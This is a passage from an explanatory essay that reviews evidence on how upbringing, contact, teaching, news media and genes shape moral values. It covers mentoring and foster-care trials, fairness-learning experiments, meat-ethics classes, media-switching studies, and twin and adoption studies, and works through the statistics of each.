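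Concern for reputation could explain some of the volunteering, since teachers and classmates can see who turns up. It is less likely to explain the results of Rao's relay race experiment. Pupils watched each other run sprints, then chose a teammate for a relay race with a cash prize. Some had to choose between a faster poor child and a slower rich one. When the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older pupils, only 6% chose the slower rich child. When it was 50 rupees, almost a third did. The sprints had already shown who was faster, so the pupils who chose the slower child were giving up a better chance of winning to avoid a poor teammate. Rao estimates that avoiding a poor teammate was worth 35 rupees to the average rich pupil without poor classmates, and 2.6 rupees to one who had them. Rich pupils with poor classmates also asked for 19% less money to attend a play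 date at a school for poor children.

A pupil who now enjoys the company of poor children he used to avoid has learned to find it rewarding. This is closer to a change in what he values than anything a dictator game can show, though it might still have happened because contact corrected a belief, such as that poor children are unfriendly.

### Institutions and foster homes in Bucharest

The children in these studies all had a home and somebody to look after them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, studied children who had no family and little individual care. Its researchers recruited 136 infants and toddlers from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would move to a trained foster family and who would stay, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social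 enrichment*. They let children leave the institutions later, and many in the group that stayed eventually went to live with families, so comparing the two groups probably understates the harm of growing up in an institution.

The outcome closest to morality is callous-unemotional traits at age 12. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports no significant difference between the groups' average scores on a questionnaire that parents filled in. But children who had stayed in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. Both findings could be true if foster care protects a few vulnerable children and makes little difference to the rest. However, the trial was small and few children probably scored above the cut-off, so this estimate is probably imprecise. The lack of a significant difference in average scores is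 another reason for caution.

The protection was stronger for boys, and among them it seemed to depend on how caregivers had responded to their distress at 42 months rather than on how warm the caregivers were. A toddler whom nobody comforts has little chance to learn what comforting is, or that one person's distress can matter to another. But we can't tell from the questionnaire exactly what such a boy failed to learn. A parent may notice that he shows no guilt without knowing whether he feels none or has never found that showing it made any difference.

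Deprivation might also affect how well children learn from later experience. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* proposes that institutional care disrupts children's ability to learn which things go together, and that this contributes to later social problems. In the example of the girl with the sweets, a child raised in an institution might have a lower learning rate, so the same praise in a good foster home would teach her less.

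Even so, help at 22 months seems to have done more than a short course in adolescence. The same review describes a trial in which teenagers in foster care spent six weeks learning meditation and other techniques meant to increase their compassion. Their self-reported callousness did not differ significantly from that of teenagers on the waiting list.

### Do the effects last into adulthood?

The people in these results were still children or adolescents. The Delhi pupils still had poor classmates when Rao tested them, so his results show the effect of contact while it continues. The Chicago children had finished their programmes more than two years earlier, and the German children were about 11 at the two-year follow-up. The Bucharest project has the longest follow-up. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports lower irritability at 16, about 14 years after the children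 moved to foster families, but being less irritable may not mean that they care more about other people.

It is tempting to extrapolate from the German trial, where the effect shrank from 0.273 to 0.217 standard deviations in two years and so kept about 80% of its size. If it went on shrinking at that rate, then ten years later, when the children were about 21, it would be

0.217 × 0.795⁵ ≈ 0.07

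But both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the data fit an effect that never fades as well as one that is gone by secondary school. Kosse and colleagues assume a lasting effect of 0.2 when they calculate what the programme is worth in adult wages. They do report that German adults whose parents had low-status jobs score 0.18 standard deviations lower on prosociality than other adults, which is similar to the gap between poorer and better-off children. Childhood differences may therefore persist, but this could be because of genes, or because many people from poorer homes go on living in similar circumstances.

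Early benefits do not reliably predict later ones either. Kosse and colleagues cite Joan McCord's 1978 thirty-year follow-up of a childhood programme as an example of harmful long-run effects. The German children, born between 2002 and 2004, are now in their early twenties. Repeating the dictator games with them would directly test whether a year with a mentor still affects how much they give.

### Why a real effect can explain little of the variation

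Suppose that the mentoring effect is real and permanent. It still accounts for very little of the difference between one child and another. If a fraction p of children get something that raises their scores by d standard deviations, the share of the variance it explains is roughly

p(1 − p)d²

In the German comparison just after the programme, 180 of 494 children had received the offer of a mentor, so p is 0.364 and the share is

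0.364 × 0.636 × 0.273² ≈ 0.017

The mentoring lottery explains 1.7% of the variance, the same figure that Kosse and colleagues report. The other 98.3% is variance among children who had the same lottery result. In an ordinary city, where perhaps one child in a hundred has such a mentor, mentoring would explain less than 0.1% of the variance, although each mentored child would benefit just as much. In Delhi, having poor classmates had a larger effect on giving to the poor, but it would still explain less than 5% of the variance if exactly half of the pupils had such classmates.

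Severe deprivation is an extreme case of the same thing. Growing up in an institution may greatly harm a child's capacity to care about others, but in most countries few children grow up this way, so it explains little of the difference among children there.

Differences between ordinary homes may also matter less than whether a child has a mentor. The German programme had the largest effect on children whose mothers scored low on prosociality, and almost no effect on those whose mothers scored high. If a child needs only one or two kind, attentive adults, most homes already provide them, and a kinder home would add little.

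But upbringing as a whole could explain more than 1.7% of the variance in the children's scores. A mentor is one influence among many, and ten unrelated influences of this size would together explain 17%. Measurement error also makes every influence look smaller. If half the variance were noise, for example because a child felt tired or disliked the toys on offer that day, the mentor would explain 3.4% of the real variance.

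The best single figure for ordinary homes in these studies comes from the German children who were not offered mentors. Their family's social position, their mother's prosociality and the time they spent doing things with her accounted for a combined 9.8% of the variance in their scores. The true contribution of upbringing could be smaller, because some of that variance may be genetic, or larger, because the figure leaves out fathers, siblings, teachers and friends.

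## Does a different information environment change adults' moral preferences?

The mentoring, preschool and classroom experiments tested people who were still growing up, but adults can also pick up new moral preferences, at least for a short while. In *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), people played a game in which another player gave them an unfair share of some money. They could punish that player, or take compensation and leave the player alone. In the first phase they strongly preferred compensation. In the second phase they decided for someone else who had received an unfair share, and after every decision they learned what this person would have wanted. In the last phase they received unfair shares themselves again. Those who had decided for someone who preferred harsh punishment now punished more than they had at the start.

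The effect appeared both in the laboratory and online. FeldmanHall and colleagues model the learning with a reinforcement rule much like the one for the girl with the sweets. They conclude that one stranger's preferences are enough to shift a person's own, even without explicit social pressure.

### Learning a stranger's sense of fairness

A follow-up, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, gives a better idea of the size of the effect and what people learn. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. In the first of two experiments, 200 Americans responded to offers for themselves, then made 100 decisions for a "teacher" who told them after each one what she would have preferred, and then responded for themselves again. Half had a teacher who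 wanted to reject offers only when she would get less than the proposer, and the other half had one who also wanted to reject offers that gave her more.

The rejection rate changed more in the second group than in the first, by 15 percentage points more for offers of 90 cents out of a dollar and 10 points more for offers of 70 cents. The second group's fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

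The researchers think the participants worked out the teacher's underlying preferences instead of learning a separate response to each offer. In a standard formula for fairness, someone who gets more than the other player values an offer at

own share − g × (own share − other's share)

where g measures how guilty she feels about being better off. She values 70 cents out of a dollar at 70 − 40g, so she will reject it only if g is above 1.75. With g at 1.75, she would value 90 cents at

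90 − 1.75 × 80 = −50

So anyone who sees her reject 70 cents can predict that she would reject 90 as well. In the second experiment, participants never found out what the teacher thought of the most unequal offers, but the two groups still came to differ by 12 points in how often they rejected 90 cents.

One of the paper's reviewers remains unconvinced, because the experiments had no comparison group without a teacher. In the second experiment, the difference at 90 cents arose mainly because people whose teacher accepted such offers became less likely to reject them. They may have learned that it is fine to take the money, while the other group learned little. The reviewer adds that simpler learners can also generalise. Behaviourists taught an infant called Little Albert to fear rats, and he came to fear rabbits too, though he presumably had no theory of animals.

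Conformity could explain much of this, since a participant may take the stranger's wishes as a sign of what most people do or what the experimenters hope to see. Practice could matter too. *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself* (FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, 2014) reports that people punish more readily for someone else than for themselves, so the second phase may get participants used to an option they would normally avoid.

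But conformity can also change how people feel. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) reports that people feel stronger punitive emotions when they think others condemn the same act. If these stronger emotions persist when people are no longer around those others, conformity may be one way an internalised reward begins. Testing people again a month later, in an unrelated setting, would help show whether they persist.

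### One class about eating meat

The strongest field evidence comes from an ordinary philosophy course. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. One week, about half the students read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and the rest read one arguing that spending money on luxuries instead of giving it to charity is wrong. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes and got a link to an optional film. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it.

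About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 51.6% to 45.3% in the meat group, and went from 51.6% to 51.9% in the charity group. The relative drop in the meat group was

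(51.6 − 45.3) / 51.6 ≈ 12%

or about one meat purchase in eight. Many students seem to have cut down a little. The researchers looked for new vegetarians and found only one student who clearly fitted the description.

Nobody had told the students that researchers would look at their receipts, so they had no reason to buy differently to impress the researchers, although friends in the queue could see what they bought. The assignment of topics was a weaker part of the design, because the teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. There were only 15 assistants, so one or two persuasive ones could have affected the results. Among one assistant's students, 59% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with only 27% of another's.

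The researchers found no effect on a second measure. They gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 90% of those who used them bought meat or fish, whichever topic they had discussed. But with 373 vouchers redeemed, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the receipts, where the class multiplied the odds of buying meat by about 0.78. The same effect at the restaurant would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the share buying meat or fish would fall only from 90% to about 87.5%.

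Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a similar experiment with 730 students and a more varied group of assistants (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, but stayed constant among students who had not taken the courses. Only 113 of the 730 students had used their cards, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Half of the classes watched footage from factory farms, which had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students whose assistant had told them he or she was not a vegetarian also became more critical of eating meat.

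The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the first result to be real but could not rule out an unknown confound. The replication makes a confound less likely, though the same team ran it at the same university.

It is harder to tell what changed in the students. Some may have learned how farms treat animals and changed only their beliefs, as Bea did when she heard what her gift would achieve, while others may have started to give animals more moral weight. Receipts can't distinguish these changes. Opinions about meat also predicted purchases poorly. In the first experiment the correlation was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variance in how much meat students bought. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues suggest that some students may have acted on a belief they already held, and that others may have come to like the look of ham less. Coming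 to like ham less is the closest of these to a change in what a person finds rewarding.

Schwitzgebel suspects that social influence explains most of the effect, because classmates and assistants made avoiding meat look normal. His co-authors give more credit to reason. Not every moral argument has this effect. Students who had read the case against luxuries were *less* inclined to avoid spending on them than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the argument, or it may have made clearer how much they would have to give up.

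### A month of CNN

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead. The viewers got $15 an hour for up to seven hours a week, and took paid quizzes to show that they were paying attention, as News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (2022) explains. Over the 30 days, a viewer could earn up to

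$15 × 7 × 30/7 = $450

The viewers who switched came to like Donald Trump less, judged Republican politicians more harshly and became more supportive of voting by mail. They were also less likely to believe that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review, their party identification and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing did not change.

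Broockman and Kalla attribute the effects partly to what they call *partisan coverage filtering*. Networks choose which facts to report based on whether those facts help their side, a practice Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. A viewer who switches channels therefore hears about different events. She may learn of something Trump did and think less of him by the standards she already had. The attitudes that stayed the same, such as those on race and policing, probably depend more on moral values. So the experiment is good evidence that a month of different news changes people's beliefs and their opinions of politicians, but weak evidence that it changes their values. It also refutes the idea that committed partisans reject whatever the other side's channel tells them.

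A month is a short time to undo the effects of years of watching Fox. Broockman and Kalla also studied people who had agreed to switch for money, and viewers who would refuse might react differently.

### New textbooks and new feeds

Governments can change what people learn for much longer. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new school textbooks at different times in different provinces, explicitly to shape students' political views. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and used the staggered timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from differences between provinces and year groups. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, took a different view of democracy in China and were more sceptical of free markets.

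These students had studied the textbooks as teenagers and still held the views at university. But trust in officials is mostly a belief about how officials behave rather than a moral preference. Scepticism about markets could also be a belief, or reflect a greater dislike of inequality. Students at an elite university also have reasons to give the approved answer, and the evidence that the new textbooks changed their behaviour was mixed.

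Most large experiments that changed adults' social media feeds have found small effects on their attitudes or none. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one arranged by an algorithm. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports that after three months this had not significantly changed users' positions on political issues or their dislike of the other party. In a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers cut the amount of content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

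Targeting hostile posts seems to have more effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's feeds on X for ten days, so that some saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party and others saw fewer. This changed how warmly they felt toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This small change is in a feeling, which is closer to a reward function than an opinion about voting by mail is. But the feeling might also have changed because a belief did, since someone who sees fewer insults aimed at the other party may conclude that it has done less to deserve them.

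The null results put an upper bound on the effect of a few months of a different feed on people who have used the platform for years and still have the same friends, newspapers and television.

### People choose what they watch

Surveys suggest much larger effects than these experiments do. WJCT's *Can changing media consumption change your political views?* (2024) reports a poll in which every Republican who watched Fox News planned to vote for Trump, compared with 79% of Republicans who got their news from less conservative sources. But Republicans who dislike Trump have a good reason to avoid Fox, so the 21-point gap doesn't show how much Fox raises support for him.

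An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose that 1,000 adults answer questions about how much the welfare of immigrants matters to them. Half of them score 60 and half score 40. Channel A covers immigrants sympathetically and Channel B doesn't, so 80% of the high scorers choose A and 80% of the low scorers choose B. The average scores of the two audiences are then

Channel A: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56

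Channel B: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44

The audiences differ by 12 points before they watch either channel. If watching channel A then raises each viewer's score by 2 points and channel B has no effect, the gap becomes 14 points. A researcher who attributes the whole gap to the channels will overestimate their effect sevenfold.

The scores of 60 and 40 may come from earlier experience, such as having immigrant neighbours, or from temperament. Genes can also affect which programmes a person seeks out. So a correlation between media and morality is compatible with almost any view of where moral differences come from. The correlation could appear even if Channel A's lectures slightly annoyed its viewers and moved their views in the opposite direction.

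Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to a channel at random, but this can mean that people with strong views watch the other side's news, which they rarely do in ordinary life. Some evidence suggests that people with the most partisan media habits hardly change their attitudes in response to news, and that when they do, they respond mostly to outlets they already agree with. Experiments can also miss slow effects. If a small difference in values leads someone to choose Channel A, and Channel A adds to that difference every year, the total after twenty years could be much larger than any one-month experiment would suggest.

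In earlier research, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found no difference between ethicists and other professors in a wide range of conduct, from giving to charity and donating blood to answering students' emails. This is striking because people who care most about morality are presumably more likely to become ethicists, and ethicists then spend decades reading moral arguments. Both should make them behave better than other professors. Ethicists may have changed as much as they were going to when they were students, or they may behave like the colleagues around them, whatever they have read.

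### Which changes last, and which concern reward?

In the fairness games, the last phase came right after the teaching, so those results could reflect a change that lasts only minutes. Meat purchases stayed lower for at least several weeks, with no sign that the effect was fading. The pandemic then prevented Schwitzgebel and his colleagues from checking whether it lasted a year.

The evidence from longer follow-ups conflicts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), in which 215 students in economics classes at Occidental College learned about either the climate and health effects of eating meat or inequality. Meat's share of the first group's meals fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a dataset of more than 100,000 meals over three years, students who had learned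 about meat and climate change cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of reverting. Even a lasting change need not involve morality, since someone who thinks meat is bad for her health has a selfish reason to avoid it.

Strohminger described the meat class's effect as "easy come, easy go", meaning that if one lesson can change what people buy, another may change it back. An internalised reward should be harder to reverse. A student who had one would feel bad about eating a hamburger even after her friends had gone back to eating meat. None of these experiments tested whether the change was internalised in this way.

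Very few studies measure anything close to reward. Most ask for opinions, which people can change without changing what they are willing to give up. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. Participants earned points, which the researchers later exchanged for money. In some rounds, a participant could take a bonus and wipe out another player's points, or give up the bonus and leave the points intact. In others, a lottery had destroyed the other player's points, and the participant could give up the bonus to restore them. The researchers designed the task so that nobody had to worry about reputation, retaliation or favours in return.

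One group of 75 people rated how appropriate each choice was on a scale from 0 to 1. The kind choices averaged 0.82 and the selfish ones 0.26. Another group of 70 people made the choices for real, and chose the kind option only 33% of the time. A lesson that raised people's ratings of kind choices would not necessarily lead them to make those choices more often.

Sacrifices that nobody else can trace to the person making them are about the best behavioural evidence of what people find rewarding, and researchers could easily add a test of them to a study of news or social media. They could also record the brain's response when a stranger gains or loses money, as Lockwood and colleagues did with electric shocks. None of the field experiments on classes, channels, textbooks and feeds did either. The meat receipts come closest, because they record real purchases by people who did not know researchers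 would see them, but avoiding a chicken sandwich is a small sacrifice when there is a vegetarian one beside it.

Lugrin and colleagues also sorted participants into four types. Some were selfish in every situation, and others only when kindness was expensive. A third type chose whatever produced the most money in total, and a fourth mainly avoided harming the other player. When the researchers changed how kindly other people behaved, or how strongly others approved of kindness, the four types reacted in fundamentally different ways. An average effect close to zero, like those in the Facebook experiments, could therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

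## What do twin and adoption studies find about moral values?

Experiments can measure how a news channel or a class about meat affects people, but researchers can't randomise everything a person learns over a lifetime. To estimate how much all that learning contributes to differences between people, behavioural geneticists compare relatives who share more or fewer genes, and relatives who grew up together or apart.

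### How the twin method works

Identical (*monozygotic*, or MZ) twins develop from one fertilised egg and have practically the same genes. Fraternal (*dizygotic*, or DZ) twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. So if identical twins resemble each other more in some moral value than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

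The method splits the variance in a trait into three shares. A is the genetic share, on the assumption that the effects of different genes simply add up. C is the *shared environment*, meaning influences that make children from the same home more alike. E is the *non-shared environment*, which covers everything that makes identical twins differ. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so the correlations between twins should be

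rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Solving these equations gives

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that researchers ask twins how much it matters to keep a promise to a stranger. Identical twins' answers correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Then

A = 2(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4

C = 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1

E = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Genes account for 40% of the variance, the shared environment for 10% and the non-shared environment for 50%.

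Real data sometimes fit the formulas just as well. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* measured cooperativeness, a trait that includes empathy and helpfulness. The correlation was 0.59 in 423 identical pairs and 0.40 in 408 fraternal pairs. The formulas put the genetic share of the variation at 38%, the shared environment's at 21% and the non-shared environment's at 41%, and the paper's more elaborate model gave the same figures. But even with 831 pairs, the genetic share could plausibly lie between 19% and 57%, and the shared environment's between 4% and 37%. Twin studies need to be large because the formulas double the errors in the correlations.

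### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that people have an innate readiness for several kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. If genes partly explain why people differ in these concerns, scores on the theory's questionnaire should be heritable. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this on Australian twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They found little evidence of heritability, and people's scores changed a good deal between two surveys taken about two years apart.

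The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, objected that they had barely measured moral foundations. Their first survey had only two questions for each of the five foundations, and three of the ten were questions that Haidt's own team had tried and dropped. In data from 28,596 people who had answered a longer questionnaire, he found that the same ten questions had an average *reliability* (roughly the share of the variance in scores that isn't noise) of 0.53. It was 0.71 with four questions per foundation and 0.74 with six.

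Noise lowers heritability because a careless answer by one twin has nothing to do with how the other twin answers, so it counts as non-shared environment. If concern for loyalty is really 50% heritable, the scores will show

two questions: 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 27%

six questions: 0.74 × 0.5 = 37%

Smith and colleagues defended the short version by showing that each two-question score correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with a four-question score. Haidt pointed out that the four-question score included the same two questions. When he filled four columns with random digits, the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

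Haidt helped create the theory, so he had a stake in the outcome, but he is clearly right about the measure. Better questions might not have changed the conclusion, though, because noise of this size should reduce the heritability estimate by only about half. Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalyzed the data and deliberately tried to make heritability look as high as possible, for example by dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Their highest estimates were 12% to 14% with ten questions and 23% to 24% with twenty, and models without any genetic influence fitted equally well. Dividing by Haidt's reliabilities raises these estimates to about 25% and 33%. That correction is crude, since his reliabilities were measured in other people and separately for each foundation, but it suggests that noise explains only part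 of the low heritability.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) found a very different result in two twin samples totalling 2,020 people. They grouped care and fairness as *individualising* concerns, and loyalty, authority and purity as *binding* concerns. Genes accounted for 49% of the variance in individualising concerns, 66% in binding concerns and 40% in a general concern with morality that influenced all five.

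Zakharin and Bates also had only abbreviated questionnaires, so much of the difference probably comes from the statistical model. They estimated *latent factors*, which are underlying traits inferred from what people's answers have in common. Random errors in answering one question don't affect the factor, so its heritability is usually higher than that of the raw scores. But this heritability is a percentage of the factor's variance, and the factor accounts for only part of the variance in people's answers. If a binding factor accounted for half of the variance in answers about loyalty, and 66% of the factor's variance were genetic, then genes would explain only 33% of the variance in those answers through that factor.

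The general factor could also reflect a tendency to choose high ratings. Some moral foundations questions ask people how relevant different considerations are to their moral judgments, and Haidt found that some people rate nearly everything as highly relevant. In a representative American sample, these questions had a combined reliability of 0.89, which is suspiciously high for questions meant to measure five different concerns. If genes affect this tendency, researchers who use this format could mistake it for a heritable concern with morality.

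Correcting for measurement error doesn't always produce high heritability for binding concerns. In an analysis of 273 German twin pairs that made this correction, genes accounted for 76% of the variance in concern about harm but apparently for none in concern about authority, where the shared environment accounted for 33%. Only 102 of the pairs were identical, so the margin of error could plausibly be 40 percentage points either way. Zakharin and Bates's result deserves more weight because their sample was larger. However, they could not tell whether the differences between foundations such as loyalty and authority are purely learned or whether their study was too weak to detect the genes involved.

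### From raw scores to hidden traits

The effect of the model is easier to see in a study that reports both the twin correlations and the factors. Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022), in *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled*, surveyed 610 pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65. The twins answered eight questions about how strongly they react to injustice, two for each of four positions a person can be in. One of the questions for victims was whether they agreed that "It makes me angry when others are undeservingly better off than me". Applying the formulas to the reported correlations gives these shares:

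| Position | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| Observer | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| Beneficiary | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Perpetrator | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.74 |

A share of variance can't be negative, so the negative values may be due to chance or to genes whose effects don't simply add up.

Eftedal and colleagues then inferred two traits behind these answers: a *principled* sensitivity, which makes people react more to injustice whoever suffers it, and an *opportunistic* one, which makes people quick to notice injustice against themselves and slow to notice their own. Genes accounted for 45% of the variance in the first and 69% in the second, compared with 20% to 40% in the raw scores. But these two factors, together with a third that may only reflect how the researchers worded the questions,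 explained on average just 40% of the variance in each answer, so the 69% applies to the inferred opportunistic trait and not to differences in how people respond to injustice in general.

The Norwegian study's best models also left out the shared environment (C). Researchers often compare models by a score that penalises complexity, and they drop C if the model fits almost as well without it. In the promise example, the true value of C is 10%, but a study with 300 pairs of each kind would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so researchers would often drop C. A model with only A and E would then put the genetic share at about 51% instead of 40%, because it attributes all the resemblance between twins to genes. So when a twin study reports no shared environment, the effect is often just too small for the study to detect. Dropping C probably made little difference in Norway,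 since C was close to zero or negative for three of the four positions.

### Dilemmas, impartial concern and values

Smith and Hatemi, who had doubted that moral foundations are heritable, found consistent and significant heritability in twins' responses to trolley-type dilemmas. So Smith's earlier result did not come from a general reluctance to find genetic influences on morality. How to interpret this heritability depends on what the dilemmas measure. Smith and Hatemi mention a finding by Guy Kahane and colleagues that people's willingness to sacrifice someone in such dilemmas has little to do with their other utilitarian beliefs. A person may approve of the sacrifice because she cares about the five people it saves, or because she doesn't much mind harming the one.

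*Genetic origins of Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy*, by Timothy Bates, used questionnaire data from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia to study two moral attitudes (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*). *Impartial beneficence* is the view that everyone's well-being should count equally, and *instrumental harm* is the view that harming some people is acceptable if it helps others more. Impartial beneficence was 58% heritable and instrumental harm was 42% heritable, with minimal evidence that the shared environment affected either. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent.

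Of these measures, impartial beneficence comes closest to moral weight. Bates found that among Australian twins, genes explain more than half of the variation in how strongly people endorse giving strangers equal weight. But people can endorse this without giving anything up, so the result doesn't show how much the same twins would sacrifice for a stranger.

Psychologists have studied broader values, such as benevolence, achievement, tradition and independence, for longer. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed every published twin study of these values. In most of the studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less. This range is probably biased upward because it leaves out estimates that were not significant, and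 a small study can reach significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

Genes already seem to matter in childhood. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, asked 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 about their values. Genes accounted for 34% of the variation in how much children preferred tradition and security to new experiences, and 49% of the variation in how much they put other people's welfare ahead of their own success and power. Experiences the twins didn't share and measurement error accounted for the rest. The lack of any effect from shared environment is surprising if children copy their values from their parents, because twins of this age still live with the same parents.

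Altruism is sometimes less heritable than other values. Keller and colleagues (1992) studied what twins raised apart wanted from their work, and estimated heritability at 18% for altruism and 56% for achievement.

### Where the home matters more

A person's home has more influence on which groups she joins. *The Genetics of Politics* (Hatemi and McDermott, 2012) reviews twin studies and finds that genes matter substantially for general ideology, such as how conservative someone is, but very little for party identification, which depends much more on upbringing. Eaves and colleagues (1990) similarly found that religious affiliation ran strongly in families among Australian twins and their parents, but almost entirely for reasons other than genes.

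Waller and colleagues (1990) studied twins raised together and twins raised apart, and attributed 52% of the variation in religious values to genes. Someone may be Catholic because her parents were, while her genes influence how much being Catholic matters to her. The doctoral thesis *Origins and structure of social and political attitudes* reports that needs for community and for certainty about existence accounted for all of the genetic influence on religiosity. If so, these genes influence needs that something other than religion might also meet.

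Political party and church affect morality because each brings its own friends, rules and sermons. A twin study of general attitudes could find no effect of the shared environment even if parents had chosen which of these communities their children joined. The shared environment has a modest influence on most adult traits. But *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, argues that this pattern doesn't establish how much the shared environment influences any particular trait. The paper cites several abnormal traits on which its influence is fairly strong and lasts into adulthood.

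Adoption offers a more direct test of what parents pass on other than genes. If adopted children grow up to share their adoptive parents' views, upbringing is the likely cause. Suppose that parents' and adult children's political views correlate at 0.35 in biological families and 0.15 in adoptive ones. The 0.15 is an estimate of the effect of upbringing. Parents and biological children have half their genes in common, so the genetic share of the variance is roughly

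2(0.35 − 0.15) = 0.4

*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families* (Willoughby et al., 2021) used this kind of comparison in 394 families whose children were over 30 on average. For most of the seven attitudes measured, parents had passed on their views both genetically and by other means. Parental upbringing mattered most for general political orientation and egalitarianism, and genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism.

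This is better evidence that parents have a lasting influence than anything in the twin studies, and it concerns egalitarianism, which is clearly a moral attitude. It also doesn't fit well with the usual summary that upbringing shapes party labels but not ideology. But adoption studies have weaknesses too. Agencies screen adoptive parents, so few are very poor or neglectful, and the studies will miss whatever harm the worst homes do. Agencies may also place children with parents who resemble the birth parents, which would make some genetic resemblance look like an effect of upbringing.

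### Do the assumptions hold?

The twin formulas assume that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, apart from those that their genes bring about. This is the *equal environments assumption*. Parents may dress identical twins alike, and friends may treat them as a unit. Suppose that this raises the correlation between identical twins in the promise example from 0.5 to 0.55. The formulas then give

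A = 2(0.55 − 0.3) = 0.5

C = 2 × 0.3 − 0.55 = 0.05

A small violation has moved the genetic share from 40% to 50% and halved the shared environment's.

Researchers can check the assumption with ordinary siblings, who share half of their genes on average, though some pairs share slightly more than others. If pairs who share more DNA are also more alike, different treatment of identical and fraternal twins can't be the reason. For height, this method gives the same heritability as twin studies, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. That is reassuring about height, but twins can influence each other's moral views in a way they can't influence each other's height. If identical twins keep in closer touch than fraternal twins, some of what looks genetic in their moral views could be mutual persuasion.

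The formulas also assume that couples do not resemble each other in the trait. In politics and religion they often do, partly because people choose partners who agree with them. Their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes. If they share 60% in the promise example, where A is 0.4 and C is 0.1, their correlation will be

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.34

The formulas then give a genetic share of 32% and a shared-environment share of 18%. So *assortative mating*, the tendency of couples to resemble each other, makes upbringing look more important than it is.

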